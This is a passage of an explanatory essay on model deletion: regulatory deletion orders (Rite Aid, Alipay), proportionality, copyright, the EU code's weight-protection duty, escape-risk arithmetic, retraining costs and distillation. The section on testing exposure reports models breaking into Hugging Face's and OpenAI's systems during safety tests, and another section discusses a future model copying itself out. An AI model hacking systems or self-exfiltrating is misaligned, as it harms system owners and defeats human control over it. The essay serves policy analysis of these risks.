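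The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by covering copies that other organisations held. The FTC accused Rite Aid of using a biased face recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave the company 45 days to delete the customers' photos and videos, and any models derived from them, and to swear that it had done so. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify everyone it had given this material to, tell them to delete it, and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward any replies to the FTC.

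This procedure could still miss copies. Rite Aid had to ask recipients to confirm deletion, but the order could not guarantee that they would reply or reply truthfully. The duty covered organisations that had received material directly from Rite Aid, but not those that had received it from another recipient. It also excluded government entities, so the clause did not require Rite Aid to contact a police department that had received photos.

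The FTC does not always insist on complete deletion. Wilf-Townsend notes that its 2023 order against Ring, a maker of home security cameras, required the company to destroy models derived from customers' videos unless this was "technically infeasible". Such an exception is risky for weights, because a developer could use its own poor records to argue that it is unable to find every copy.

### South Korea's order to Alipay

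In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay Singapore, part of the Chinese payments group, to destroy a model that predicted whether customers of Apple's App Store would have enough money to pay. According to the commission's announcement (PIPC, 2025), the Korean company Kakao Pay had sent Alipay its users' data three times in 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. From June 2019 to May 2024 Kakao Pay sent data every day, including account balances and recent payments. The data eventually covered about 40 million people, most of whom did not use Kakao Pay with an Apple device.

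The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won ($4.2 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model but did not announce a fine for the company. The announcement gives no deadline and does not explain how anyone would check that Alipay had complied.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, argues in IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* that an order of this kind removes the asset an AI developer hopes to make money from. European regulators, by contrast, had so far concentrated on the underlying data. Min advises companies to prepare for such orders by recording where each dataset came from and building systems that let them remove particular data or a whole model.

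Kakao Pay challenged its own punishment in court and lost. In June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court ruled that its users had agreed to identity checks and billing, but not to the use of their data for the scores (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The judgment supports the commission's finding that users had not validly consented to the use of the data behind the model, but it did not decide whether the order to Alipay was lawful. Kakao Pay was reportedly considering an appeal (The Asia Business Daily, *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*).

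### The case for destroying models

Supporters of the remedy argue that deleting only the data leaves the wrongdoer with most of the benefit, because by the time a regulator intervenes, the company may already have trained a model and no longer need the data. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, said companies should learn from deletion that collecting data illegally is "Not worth it". Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) compares the Everalbum order to the "fruit of the poisonous tree", a doctrine under which US courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search.

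The model can also keep causing harm. Researchers have extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data, word for word, from ChatGPT. A model trained on private records can infer someone's health or sexual orientation even if their records were never in the data. The law professor Tiffany Li calls what remains after the data are gone an "algorithmic shadow".

Regulators can fine a company instead, but they find it hard to set fines high enough to outweigh a large technology company's profits, and a company that pays can keep using the model. Private plaintiffs also struggle, because US courts often hesitate to assign a monetary value to a loss of privacy. An order to delete the model does not require assigning one.

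### The "no bad bytes" rule

Wilf-Townsend accepts these advantages but argues that the FTC's wording could produce grossly disproportionate penalties. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because a company must destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful. The rule applies regardless of how much that data contributed, whether the company knew about the problem, or how much the model is worth.

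This mattered little in the early cases, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had apparently built specialised tools mainly from the disputed data. It would matter a great deal for a large language model. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Wilf-Townsend imagines a court finding that a developer had unlawfully used one 500-word blog post. That is about 670 tokens, or one part in 20 billion of GPT-4's training data. If every token had contributed equally to the estimated $78 million training cost, the post's share would be less than half a cent, yet the rule would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model.

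The comparison with disgorgement does not support such an order either. A court that orders disgorgement takes only the profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must at least reasonably estimate that profit. Wilf-Townsend also expects that a rule without this limit would discourage the development of useful models and allow something close to extortion, since anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a large settlement.

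Wilf-Townsend proposes that judges begin by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of the value did, he considers deletion usually appropriate. If not, the judge should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, then compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, including the effects on the public. He draws on cases in which someone builds over a neighbour's boundary. Courts usually let the building stand and award the neighbour money if the intrusion is small, accidental and expensive to remove.

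Judges should also ask whether a milder order would work. They could require the developer to filter the model's answers, fine-tune it, or pay a fee each time it reproduces protected material. None of these is fully reliable. Bogen and colleagues point out that even a model retrained without particular images of Spider-Man might still be able to draw him, because models generalise from other examples. Wilf-Townsend concedes that deletion might sometimes be preferable simply because a court could administer it more easily than it could supervise filters for years.

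Wilf-Townsend's test works best at the extremes. Valuing the data is harder when a developer fine-tunes a general model on a small, unlawful but very useful dataset. A court might then order the developer to destroy only the fine-tuned version. The developer could return to an earlier checkpoint that was not trained on the disputed data, if it had kept one. Another difficulty is that many small claims can add up to a large one. He suggests that class actions are the best way to weigh them together.

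The proposal would also make some deletion orders negotiable. A private plaintiff who won one could accept payment instead of enforcing it, which would leave the model in place. Wilf-Townsend considers this reasonable because the plaintiff can decide whether the money is worth more than the model's destruction. Regulators have less freedom to make such a bargain, because they cannot know what it would be worth to each victim and might not consider it a legitimate use of their powers.

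A company's culpability may not predict whether regulators order it to delete its models, either. The FTC alleged that Amazon repeatedly found over several years that it was not deleting location data from its Alexa app when customers asked, and did not fix the problem. Yet the 2023 order in that case, which also concerned children's voice recordings, let Amazon keep its existing models and only restricted how it could use deleted recordings in future.

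### Copyright claims against large models

The first major test of model deletion for a large language model may come from copyright law. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, the New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. The US Copyright Act allows a judge to order the destruction of items used to make infringing copies, but does not require it. The judge would have to consider whether money could repair the harm and whether the order would serve the public interest. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on whether model deletion was appropriate, since the judges in the Kurbo and Rite Aid cases were approving settlements.

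In a case brought by the music collecting society GEMA against Suno, which makes an AI song generator, the Munich regional court found that the model itself contained copies of songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3, a compressed file that reproduces a song imperfectly. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI. If the German view prevails, copyright owners could ask courts to treat a weights file as an infringing copy in its own right, even if the developer filters the model's output. They would still have to persuade a judge that destroying the file was proportionate.

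### When a company has to keep the evidence

A company that is being sued generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and the model may be the most important evidence in the case. A newspaper suing a developer over copied articles might need the model to show that it can reproduce them, and the developer might need it to show that this rarely happens. If the developer deleted the model before the case ended, even for good safety reasons, the newspaper could accuse the developer of destroying evidence.

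The Everalbum order addressed this conflict by letting the company keep anything that another law, a court order or the rules on evidence required it to keep. Everalbum had to tell the FTC in detail what it was keeping and why, and to swear within 30 days of the end of each such obligation that it had deleted the material. If a separate lawsuit over the same model had lasted four years, Everalbum could have kept a copy for four years and a month despite the 90-day deadline. A developer facing several lawsuits would have to wait for the last one to end before deleting the model.

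Someone could still steal a model preserved as evidence. A court could reduce this risk by having the developer keep one encrypted copy, leave the key with a neutral custodian, and delete every other copy. Once the case ended, the custodian could destroy the key.

### How long the EU's code protects weights

The American and Korean orders all arose from how a company obtained or used data, so they offer no basis for destroying a lawfully trained model that turns out to be dangerous. The EU's rules address danger directly, but they let the developer decide whether to delete the model.

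The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits developers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release until the parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on such models from 2 August 2026, including by recalling the models.

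Under this wording, a developer must protect a model's weights for as long as it has them, even after withdrawing the model from service. A developer that switches off a model in 2027 but keeps the weights must still protect them in 2037. If it deletes the weights but a backup takes 180 days to expire, it must protect the backup for those 180 days. A company that promises to preserve its models for as long as it exists, as Anthropic does, may therefore be committing itself to protect them for just as long.

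In practice the obligation may end much sooner, because the code exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. If open models trail closed ones by a year or less, many closed models could qualify within about a year of release. The exemption is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But capabilities are hard to compare when a model is weaker overall and still better at one dangerous task, such as designing a virus.

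Under the code, either publication or deletion ends the duty to protect a model's weights, although the two have opposite effects on who can use the model. This makes sense for a rule about theft, because nobody needs to steal a public file. However, the code does not specify who has to publish the weights. A developer whose weights leaked onto a file-sharing network, as Meta's did in 2023, could argue that its own failure to protect them had ended its duty. A safer rule would end the duty only after deletion or a release that the developer had assessed and chosen.

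### Copies that an order cannot reach

Court orders and regulations work through people whom the authorities can identify and punish. The Everalbum and Rite Aid orders bound the companies, their staff, and anyone who knew of the order and was working with them. The person who signs the sworn statement of deletion risks prosecution for perjury, and so has a strong reason to search carefully. But that person can swear only to what the company knows about its own storage, and no inspection could fully verify the statement.

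National borders also make these orders harder to enforce. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) describes the order to Alipay as a rare case of cross-border enforcement. The Korean commission can pressure a foreign company that wants to do business in Korea, but it would ordinarily need help from the authorities in Singapore or China to search servers there. It can also attach conditions to its orders. In April 2025, according to the IAPP article, it ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to delete data exported from Korea and required follow-up audits.

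Wilf-Townsend notes that court orders typically do not bind people who were not part of the case, so an order telling Meta to delete its LLaMA model would not apply to the millions of copies that others hold. He finds it unclear whether a judge should still order Meta to delete its own copy. Deletion would do little to help someone whose private data the model reveals, but refusing to order it might reward the company for having made the harm worse by publishing the weights. A court could award damages instead, though he concedes that the harms of open-weight models may be too much for individual lawsuits to resolve.

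## What early deletion undoes and what survives it

Courts that order a developer to delete a model assume that deletion after training still achieves something. Some researchers doubt this. They argue that training is the irreversible step, because once a usable file exists, nobody can be sure of getting rid of it. Others think a developer can prevent most of the harm by deleting the model before any copy leaves its control. Even then, the developer still knows how to make the model again, and the cost of doing so is falling quickly.

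### The argument that training cannot be undone

In a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, calls training a model "much less reversible" than releasing it to the public or using it internally. A developer can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing the model from its public service, and the risk from its own staff by stopping internal use. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist.

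Barnett goes further, in a table that rates how hard it would be to reverse various ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, while a state that refuses inspections could change its mind. Developing a catastrophically dangerous model is "almost impossible" to reverse, the same rating as publishing one. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, could do much of the work of developing a model that would, or could be modified to do either.

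The argument depends on three claims: training produces a usable file, someone can take a copy of that file without anyone noticing, and a copy that has been taken is permanent. Nobody disputes the first claim. The second is also true, because copying does not change the original and logs record activity only on the machines that keep them.

The spread of copied weights is permanent, with a few exceptions. Barnett accepts that if someone passed the weights to a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, though confirming this would be extremely difficult. But a future model might be able to obtain computers and copy itself onto them. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme ways to stop such a model, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

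On the opposing view, training becomes irreversible only when a first copy leaves the developer's custody, so a developer that deletes its files before then has undone the training in the respect that matters most. Häggström relies on this view when he urges Anthropic to be ready to destroy a dangerous model before someone steals it or it copies itself out. Anthropic's old deletion clauses were based on it too. METR's wording is compatible with it, because METR says that possessing weights is risky "absent strong security measures".

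The two sides are partly answering different questions. Barnett is mainly concerned with what governments can verify, and writes that it could be infeasible to prove to other states that all copies had been deleted, "even if they had been." A developer might delete every copy of a model while a rival government, unable to confirm this, kept preparing for its use. For a treaty, then, training is close to irreversible once a usable checkpoint exists. But prompt deletion can affect whether a copy gets out, which determines whether anyone can use the model.

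### How the risk of escape builds up

A simple formula shows how much difference prompt deletion could make. Suppose a model in storage has the same small chance of escaping at every moment, at a rate of h per year. The chance that a copy has escaped after t years is:

chance of escape = 1 − e^(−ht)

Here e is about 2.718. If h is 2% a year, a developer that deletes the model after three months has run a risk of 0.5%. Keeping the file for ten years raises the risk to 18%, and keeping it for thirty raises it to 45%. Nobody has measured h, which would depend on the developer's security and on how badly others want the model.

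Deletion removes only the future part of this risk. If the developer erases the file in the tenth year, the chance that a copy has already got out remains 18%. Deletion is still worthwhile because, in the other 82% of cases, it prevents a copy from getting out later.

### Exposure during training and testing

The rate of escape probably varies. During training, the weights are stored as many checkpoints on many machines, and engineers need access to them. During safety tests, the developer may give the model tools and see what it can break into.

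In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the site's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

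Reading secrets falls far short of copying out terabytes of weights, but an intruder who wanted the weights would probably start by looking for credentials. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that public release is no longer the important barrier. He expects a capable model with harmful aims to do damage during training or internal tests (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

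OpenAI also accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training while it isolated its research machines more strictly and extended its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

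If the early rate is h₁ for t₁ years and the later rate is h₂ for t₂ years, the formula becomes:

chance of escape = 1 − e^(−(h₁t₁ + h₂t₂))

Suppose the rate is 20% a year during six months of training and testing. By the end, the chance that a copy has escaped is 9.5%, and no later decision can lower it. The table continues the example beyond those six months under three choices, using invented rates.

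| What the developer does after testing | Later rate of escape | Total risk after 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model in service | 2% a year | 11% | 26% | 50% |
| Keeps one isolated offline copy | 0.2% a year | 9.7% | 11% | 15% |
| Deletes every copy | None | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Both isolation and deletion still depend on finding all the other copies, and nobody guards a file they have forgotten.

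On these figures, isolating the weights brings most of the benefit of deleting them for the first ten years. Acting earlier makes a larger difference. A developer that tested the model halfway through the six months and deleted it then would have run a 4.9% risk instead of 9.5%. METR therefore recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities earlier, try to forecast them before training, and secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models.

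A reader of Häggström's essay proposed a more elaborate form of isolation. The weights of a dangerous model could be etched on quartz glass, encrypted and buried under heavy stone, and kept in confinement like the smallpox stocks so that researchers could still study how such models arise. Häggström replied that this might sometimes make sense, but that a developer should weigh the value of the research against the risk of theft, and that an earlier promise to preserve the model should not distort this judgement.

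Studying the model would usually mean running it, which brings back much of the exposure. If researchers took the weights out of isolation for one month a year and the rate of escape returned to 20% for that month, the average over the year would be about 1.9%, almost the same as for a model in service. An isolated copy is therefore much safer if nobody touches it than if researchers use it regularly, unless they work under far stricter conditions than the original testers did.

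### What is left after a perfect deletion

A developer that erases every copy in time still has the training code, the data, the settings and logs of the run, and staff who remember what went wrong. With these it can train a similar model, much as the horsepox researchers rebuilt a virus from its published sequence. The developer could also destroy the data and logs, but its engineers would probably still know what they had learned.

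Competitors learn something too, even if they never see the weights. Before anyone has built a model with a certain ability, a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars trying and get nothing. After a developer announces one, others know that the ability is achievable and roughly how much computation it took. A developer could avoid this by keeping the model secret, and METR grants that secrecy provides some security. But METR also argues that the public deserves to know about risks that companies impose on it. Outsiders also can't ask for proof that a company has deleted a model they have never heard of.

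The original developer has a large advantage in retraining the model. If it kept its records, it could repeat the final training run without the costly experiments that led up to it. An outsider who knows only that the model existed would have to repeat many of those experiments.

### The falling cost of training it again

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about threefold a year, at which a run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If a run costs $500 million today and the cost falls threefold a year, then after three years it will be:

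$500 million ÷ 3³ ≈ $19 million

Chips are also improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that their performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost about 4.5-fold a year, to less than $6 million after three years.

Estimates of how fast the required computation falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure. The next table shows how much the rate matters for a run that costs $500 million now, leaving out chip improvements.

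| Yearly fall in computation needed | Cost after three years | Time until $5 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $63 million | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | $19 million | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | $500,000 | 2 years |
| 50-fold | $4,000 | 1.2 years |

The highest rates probably can't last for three years, because they imply that someone could match a leading model of 2026 for $4,000 in 2029, which is hard to believe. These rates are also the least certain. MIRI's method takes a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with the least computation, and fits a line through them. Epoch AI warns that such lines are often based on a handful of models, and that the approach has sometimes given results as extreme as 30,000-fold a year. Developers seldom disclose how much computation they used, and some train their models to score well on the tests researchers use to compare them.

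Comparing two models gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses this gap to calculate an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

Past improvements may also be a poor guide to the future cost of rebuilding a current model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that two changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times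 as much computation.

Someone who rebuilds a 2026 model already has both changes and can't benefit from them again, so the cost would fall more slowly than the historical average unless researchers find something equally important. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but cautiously, because the experiments were tiny and the researchers extrapolated from them to runs about 100,000 times as large. It suspects that better training data explains much of the recent improvement.

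The price of using a model that has already been trained is a separate matter. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score with a leading model has dropped five- to tenfold a year. Much of the drop comes from people moving to newer models that do the same work more cheaply, so a thief with an old weights file would benefit from only part of it. The study estimates that better software accounts for about a threefold drop a year, after excluding the effects of cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

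Deleting a dangerous model therefore mainly delays its return, and the length of the delay depends on who might rebuild it. If the cost of rebuilding it falls threefold a year, a group with $5 million to spend would have to wait about four years, while a rival company with $500 million and similar expertise would not have to wait. Barnett argues that governments would have to restrict some AI research, as well as large training runs, to hold AI back for more than a few months. Otherwise, ever fewer chips would be enough to train a dangerous model, and eventually perhaps a single consumer chip.

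### Distillation

Some of a model's abilities can also survive in another model trained on its answers. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers and trains the other model to produce similar ones. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation.

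Anyone who has saved a model's answers can keep using them for training after the original developer deletes the model. But nobody can put new questions to a deleted model, so a model trained on them can learn only what the saved answers demonstrate. If the original never displayed an ability in public, perhaps because its safeguards blocked the requests, others would have little to imitate. Deletion is therefore more effective against a model's hidden abilities than against those that millions of people have already used.

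In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. According to the advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, these campaigns are "the core" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

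According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, Anthropic had reported in February that three of the six companies, including MiniMax, held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, they would have collected about 16 billion tokens, which fit in 64 gigabytes. That is roughly 0.1% of the 13 trillion tokens that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. It is too little text to train a large model from scratch, but it could teach an already trained one how to reason through problems or use tools.

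It is disputed how much of the Chinese companies' success this explains. Just Security argues that their apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which implies that engineering did contribute. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied similar accusations earlier in the year and stressed that intellectual property is important to Beijing. Epoch AI notes that some studies still find very fast progress in training efficiency after trying to exclude distilled models. The American agencies may well have good evidence of how many requests the companies sent, but it is much harder to know what the companies would have built without the answers.

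Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improve (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Deleting the original model would cut off the answers used for distillation more completely than any detection system. But it would not affect what a distilled model had already learned, and that model's developer may have published its weights.

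### Whether people could forget how to do it

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the nuclear bomb could be partly uninvented, although people often say it can't be. Designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't fully write down, like riding a bicycle. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skills would be lost when they died, and a later government would have to repeat something close to the original invention.

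MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. Their newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

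Part of the Soviet delay came from having to make plutonium in a country devastated by war, so tacit knowledge does not explain all four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their computer programs, some with a million lines of code, could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States. Proponents of the tacit knowledge argument acknowledge that people willing to take short cuts might still build a crude device fairly quickly.

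Training a large model also takes judgement, for instance about which data to mix and what to do when a run becomes unstable. But much more of the knowledge involved is already explicit. Spinardi and MacKenzie define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, for example in computer files (Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). An engineer still has to build a bomb from its design, whereas training code carries out most of the procedure once someone supplies the data and chips. Engineers also publish their practical lessons, as in *What Broke & Why*, so some once-tacit knowledge is now in print.

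AI systems may take over more of the remaining work. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research. The skill needed to rebuild a deleted model might then be stored in the weights of another model that its owner had no reason to delete.

Nuclear skills would fade only if design work stopped everywhere for a generation, and a company that deletes one model does not stop anyone from training others. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, along with the meaning people attach to the weapons. The closest equivalent for AI would be a long international halt to advanced training and research, during which some tacit knowledge could disappear. Barnett thinks that still fairly few people can meaningfully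 advance the leading models, so other governments might notice if one state recruited them for a secret programme.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar decision about whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it is worth and development would destroy it for good. They showed that preserving the wilderness has extra value if people will learn more later, because they can still decide to develop it then. This extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, exists even if the people deciding do not dislike risk.

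The same reasoning applies to training, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a planned model will be safe and bring benefits worth 100, and a 20% chance that it will be dangerous and do harm worth 300. The expected value of training it now is:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

The expected value is positive, so training looks worthwhile. Suppose that a year's research would reveal whether the model will be safe, and that waiting that year would reduce the benefits by a tenth. The developer would then train the model only if it would be safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72. This is much better than training at once, even though training at once is better than never training.

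Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Barnett points out that nobody currently knows what abilities a system will have before it is trained. Experiments with smaller models can provide some of this information, and in August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did such experiments. Competition can also make waiting worse than training at once. If rivals would capture four-fifths of the benefits during the year, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 20 = 16.

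The example assumes that training a dangerous model does the full harm. Suppose instead that the developer will recognise the danger after training and delete the model, so that harm occurs only if a copy has already escaped. With a 10% chance of an earlier escape, training now is worth:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 74

That is slightly better than waiting. If the chance of an earlier escape is 20%, the value drops to 68 and waiting is better again. The two options are equal at about 13%. With numbers like these, whether to train depends largely on how well the developer can protect the weights for the first few months, when they are most exposed.

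Deletion is also irreversible, so quasi-option value can favour keeping a model. The OECD notes in its guidance on weighing costs and benefits that the costs of a protective policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A developer that deletes a model and later finds the danger was manageable has to pay to train it again.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a year of research will show a worrying model to be manageable, and that by then retraining will cost $167 million, a third of the original $500 million. Keeping the file for that year saves an expected $83 million. If the chance of escape from isolated storage is 0.2%, keeping the file is worthwhile if the expected harm from an escape is below about $42 billion. If the chance is 2%, as in ordinary storage, the limit falls to about $4 billion.

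A model that could help someone start a pandemic might exceed either limit, which would justify deleting it without waiting for the research. A model whose worst ability is finding software flaws that other models also find would probably fall below both. These limits are based only on the cost of retraining, and a developer might also value the exact model or the income from it. The limits will fall as retraining gets cheaper. After three more years at the same rate, retraining would cost about $6 million, and the developer would have little financial reason to keep a dangerous model. By then, many other organisations could also afford to train such a model.
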